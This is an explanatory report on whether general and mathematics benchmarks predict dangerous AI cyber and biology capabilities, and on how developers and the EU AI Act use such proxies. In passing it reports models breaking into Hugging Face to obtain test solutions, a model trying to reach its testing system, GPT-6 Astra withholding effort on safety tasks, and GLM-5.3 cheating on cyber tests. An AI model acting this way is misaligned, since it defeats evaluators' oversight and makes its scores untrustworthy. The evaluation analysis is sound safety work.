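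The general Epoch Capabilities Index was a much less specific warning sign. In September, Epoch AI said the index's frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models were introduced. On the Cyber ECI, a version of the index built from cybersecurity benchmarks, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the previous trend. Someone who watched only the general index would have expected steady progress in hacking and missed the jump. On this evidence, direct tests were a better guide to what the models could do.

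The capability tests gave less warning of what the models would do. Such tests measure whether a model succeeds at an attack that its testers request, but nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face. In the closest precedent Barry mentions, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to reach the testing system itself. The simulations also had gaps. AISI concluded from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview that the model could exploit weakly secured systems. It planned harder simulations with active monitoring and real-time defence.

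### Open-weight models and the cyber lag

A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to one whose weights anyone can download. Governments therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match the cyber abilities of today's best closed models. One shortcut is to use the general lag between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI puts at four months on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on the general index.

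Open-weight models trail closed models by longer in cybersecurity than they do in general. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, identify GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI. Mantell and Stewart report that it scores 160, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171. A forecaster who relied on the general lag would expect open-weight models to match today's best closed models in cybersecurity two or three months too early.

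For the previous version, GLM-5.2, the error would have gone in the other direction. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities but to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capabilities. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 only on narrow cyber tasks and did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. The general index therefore gives roughly the right date, but it can be off by several months either way. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some Cyber ECI scores come from only a few tests.

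A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous, and the gap in scores does not measure that danger. When a software company fixes a security hole, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the hole. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3, which scores below GPT-6 Astra, do this with Firefox in a controlled test. It built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

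Safeguards also affect how dangerous a model is without changing its ability. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no malicious framing. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its tendency to refuse. A weaker model without effective safeguards may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model behind a company's filters.

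### Biology

Mathematics scores are a reasonable guide to how well a model answers biology questions. In the statistical model with four abilities, FrontierMath scores depended mainly on the same ability as scores on chemistry and biology question tests. But answering questions is different from helping somebody do laboratory work, and practical help matters most for the risk of biological weapons.

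All five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions. These results show that the models know a lot of science, but the scores are too close together to show which model would be most useful in a laboratory. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to test with written questions, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong and working out which step caused it.

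A second kind of test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions or refuses. CAISI gave models such questions about biology and found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. This test does not check whether the answers are right, and a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly.

Researchers can measure practical help by randomly assigning people to do a harmless laboratory task with either a model or ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference in success rates is called uplift. In a pilot study of AI research, METR similarly assigned people at random to use either a new or an old model.

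Such trials need many participants. Suppose that 8 of 40 people succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it, or 20% and 35%. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) = 0.098,

so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 34 points. The trial could not rule out that the model made no difference, even though the best estimate is that it raised success by three quarters. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 25 points. A trial with 320 participants in a laboratory takes far longer than a question test, and developers may release a better model before it ends.

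Question tests are still useful for screening. If a model answers basic laboratory questions badly, a costly trial is less urgent, as long as testers have ruled out refusals and badly formatted answers. A high score is a reason to run the trial but cannot replace it. Evidence of everyday use cannot replace it either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, but common uses such as literature reviews, writing and coding are not laboratory work.

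### How developers and regulators use proxies

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability separately: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Under the framework, automated evaluations serve as proxies, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Deeper investigations, which can include testing by human experts or laboratory studies, then look for stronger evidence. Each proxy tests capability in its own domain, so a high score in mathematics does not by itself put a model over the threshold for biology.

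Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, so only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities. GPT-6 Astra also set a record on the mathematics index that month. However, Claude Opus 5.5 later equalled Astra's score on the Cyber ECI, so Astra's lead in mathematics did not make it unique in hacking ability.

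Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos includes the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the model was roughly on trend, given its greater size and the time since earlier models. He also thinks it crossed a threshold at which cyber abilities became frightening. Both can be true, because a model can cross a threshold through steady progress. A company that waited for its general index to accelerate before testing for dangerous capabilities could therefore test too late.

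The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from an even more indirect measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for training a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. With half as many tokens, it would be below the threshold regardless of its abilities. This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins and a model cannot change it by underperforming on tests. Its drawback is that better methods and data let later developers achieve the same ability with less computing power.

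The Act therefore lets developers argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and lets the European Commission designate a model below it as one that does. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The benchmarks could include mathematics, but the Act gives it no special status. Developers of designated models must then evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, so the threshold mainly determines which developers have to test their models.

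### When to test, and what scores miss

A general index is most useful for detecting that progress has sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above the October record. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that gain would take a little over four months. A jump of that size is a good reason to repeat direct tests in every dangerous domain, including those where earlier models did badly.

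A mathematics index alone is less suitable for this purpose, because a developer can improve a model's mathematics without improving much else, or improve other skills without improving its mathematics. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities regularly, for example before each release and after each large increase in training, don't have to rely on any index to detect them. Regular tests matter most for skills that depend on tools, physical work or long attacks, since general benchmarks measure these poorly.

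Direct tests can also understate what a model can do. CAISI turned off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability, but did not remove their trained tendency to refuse. A model may also withhold effort without openly refusing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research tasks.

A mathematics score can help testers detect when a model is refusing or withholding effort on a test of a dangerous capability. If a model excels at mathematics and software but does badly on a hacking test, testers have reason to check for refusals or withheld effort before concluding that it lacks the skill. They could reword the task or train the model further on similar ones, and see whether the score jumps. Testers would learn nothing from the comparison if the model also held back on the mathematics test, and a gap could reflect a real difference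 in skill.

Cheating can inflate scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes cyber tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke the rules to get some answers. A score that includes those answers overstates how well the model solves the intended problems. In cybersecurity, though, the way a model cheats may be evidence of danger, as it was when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get a test's solutions.
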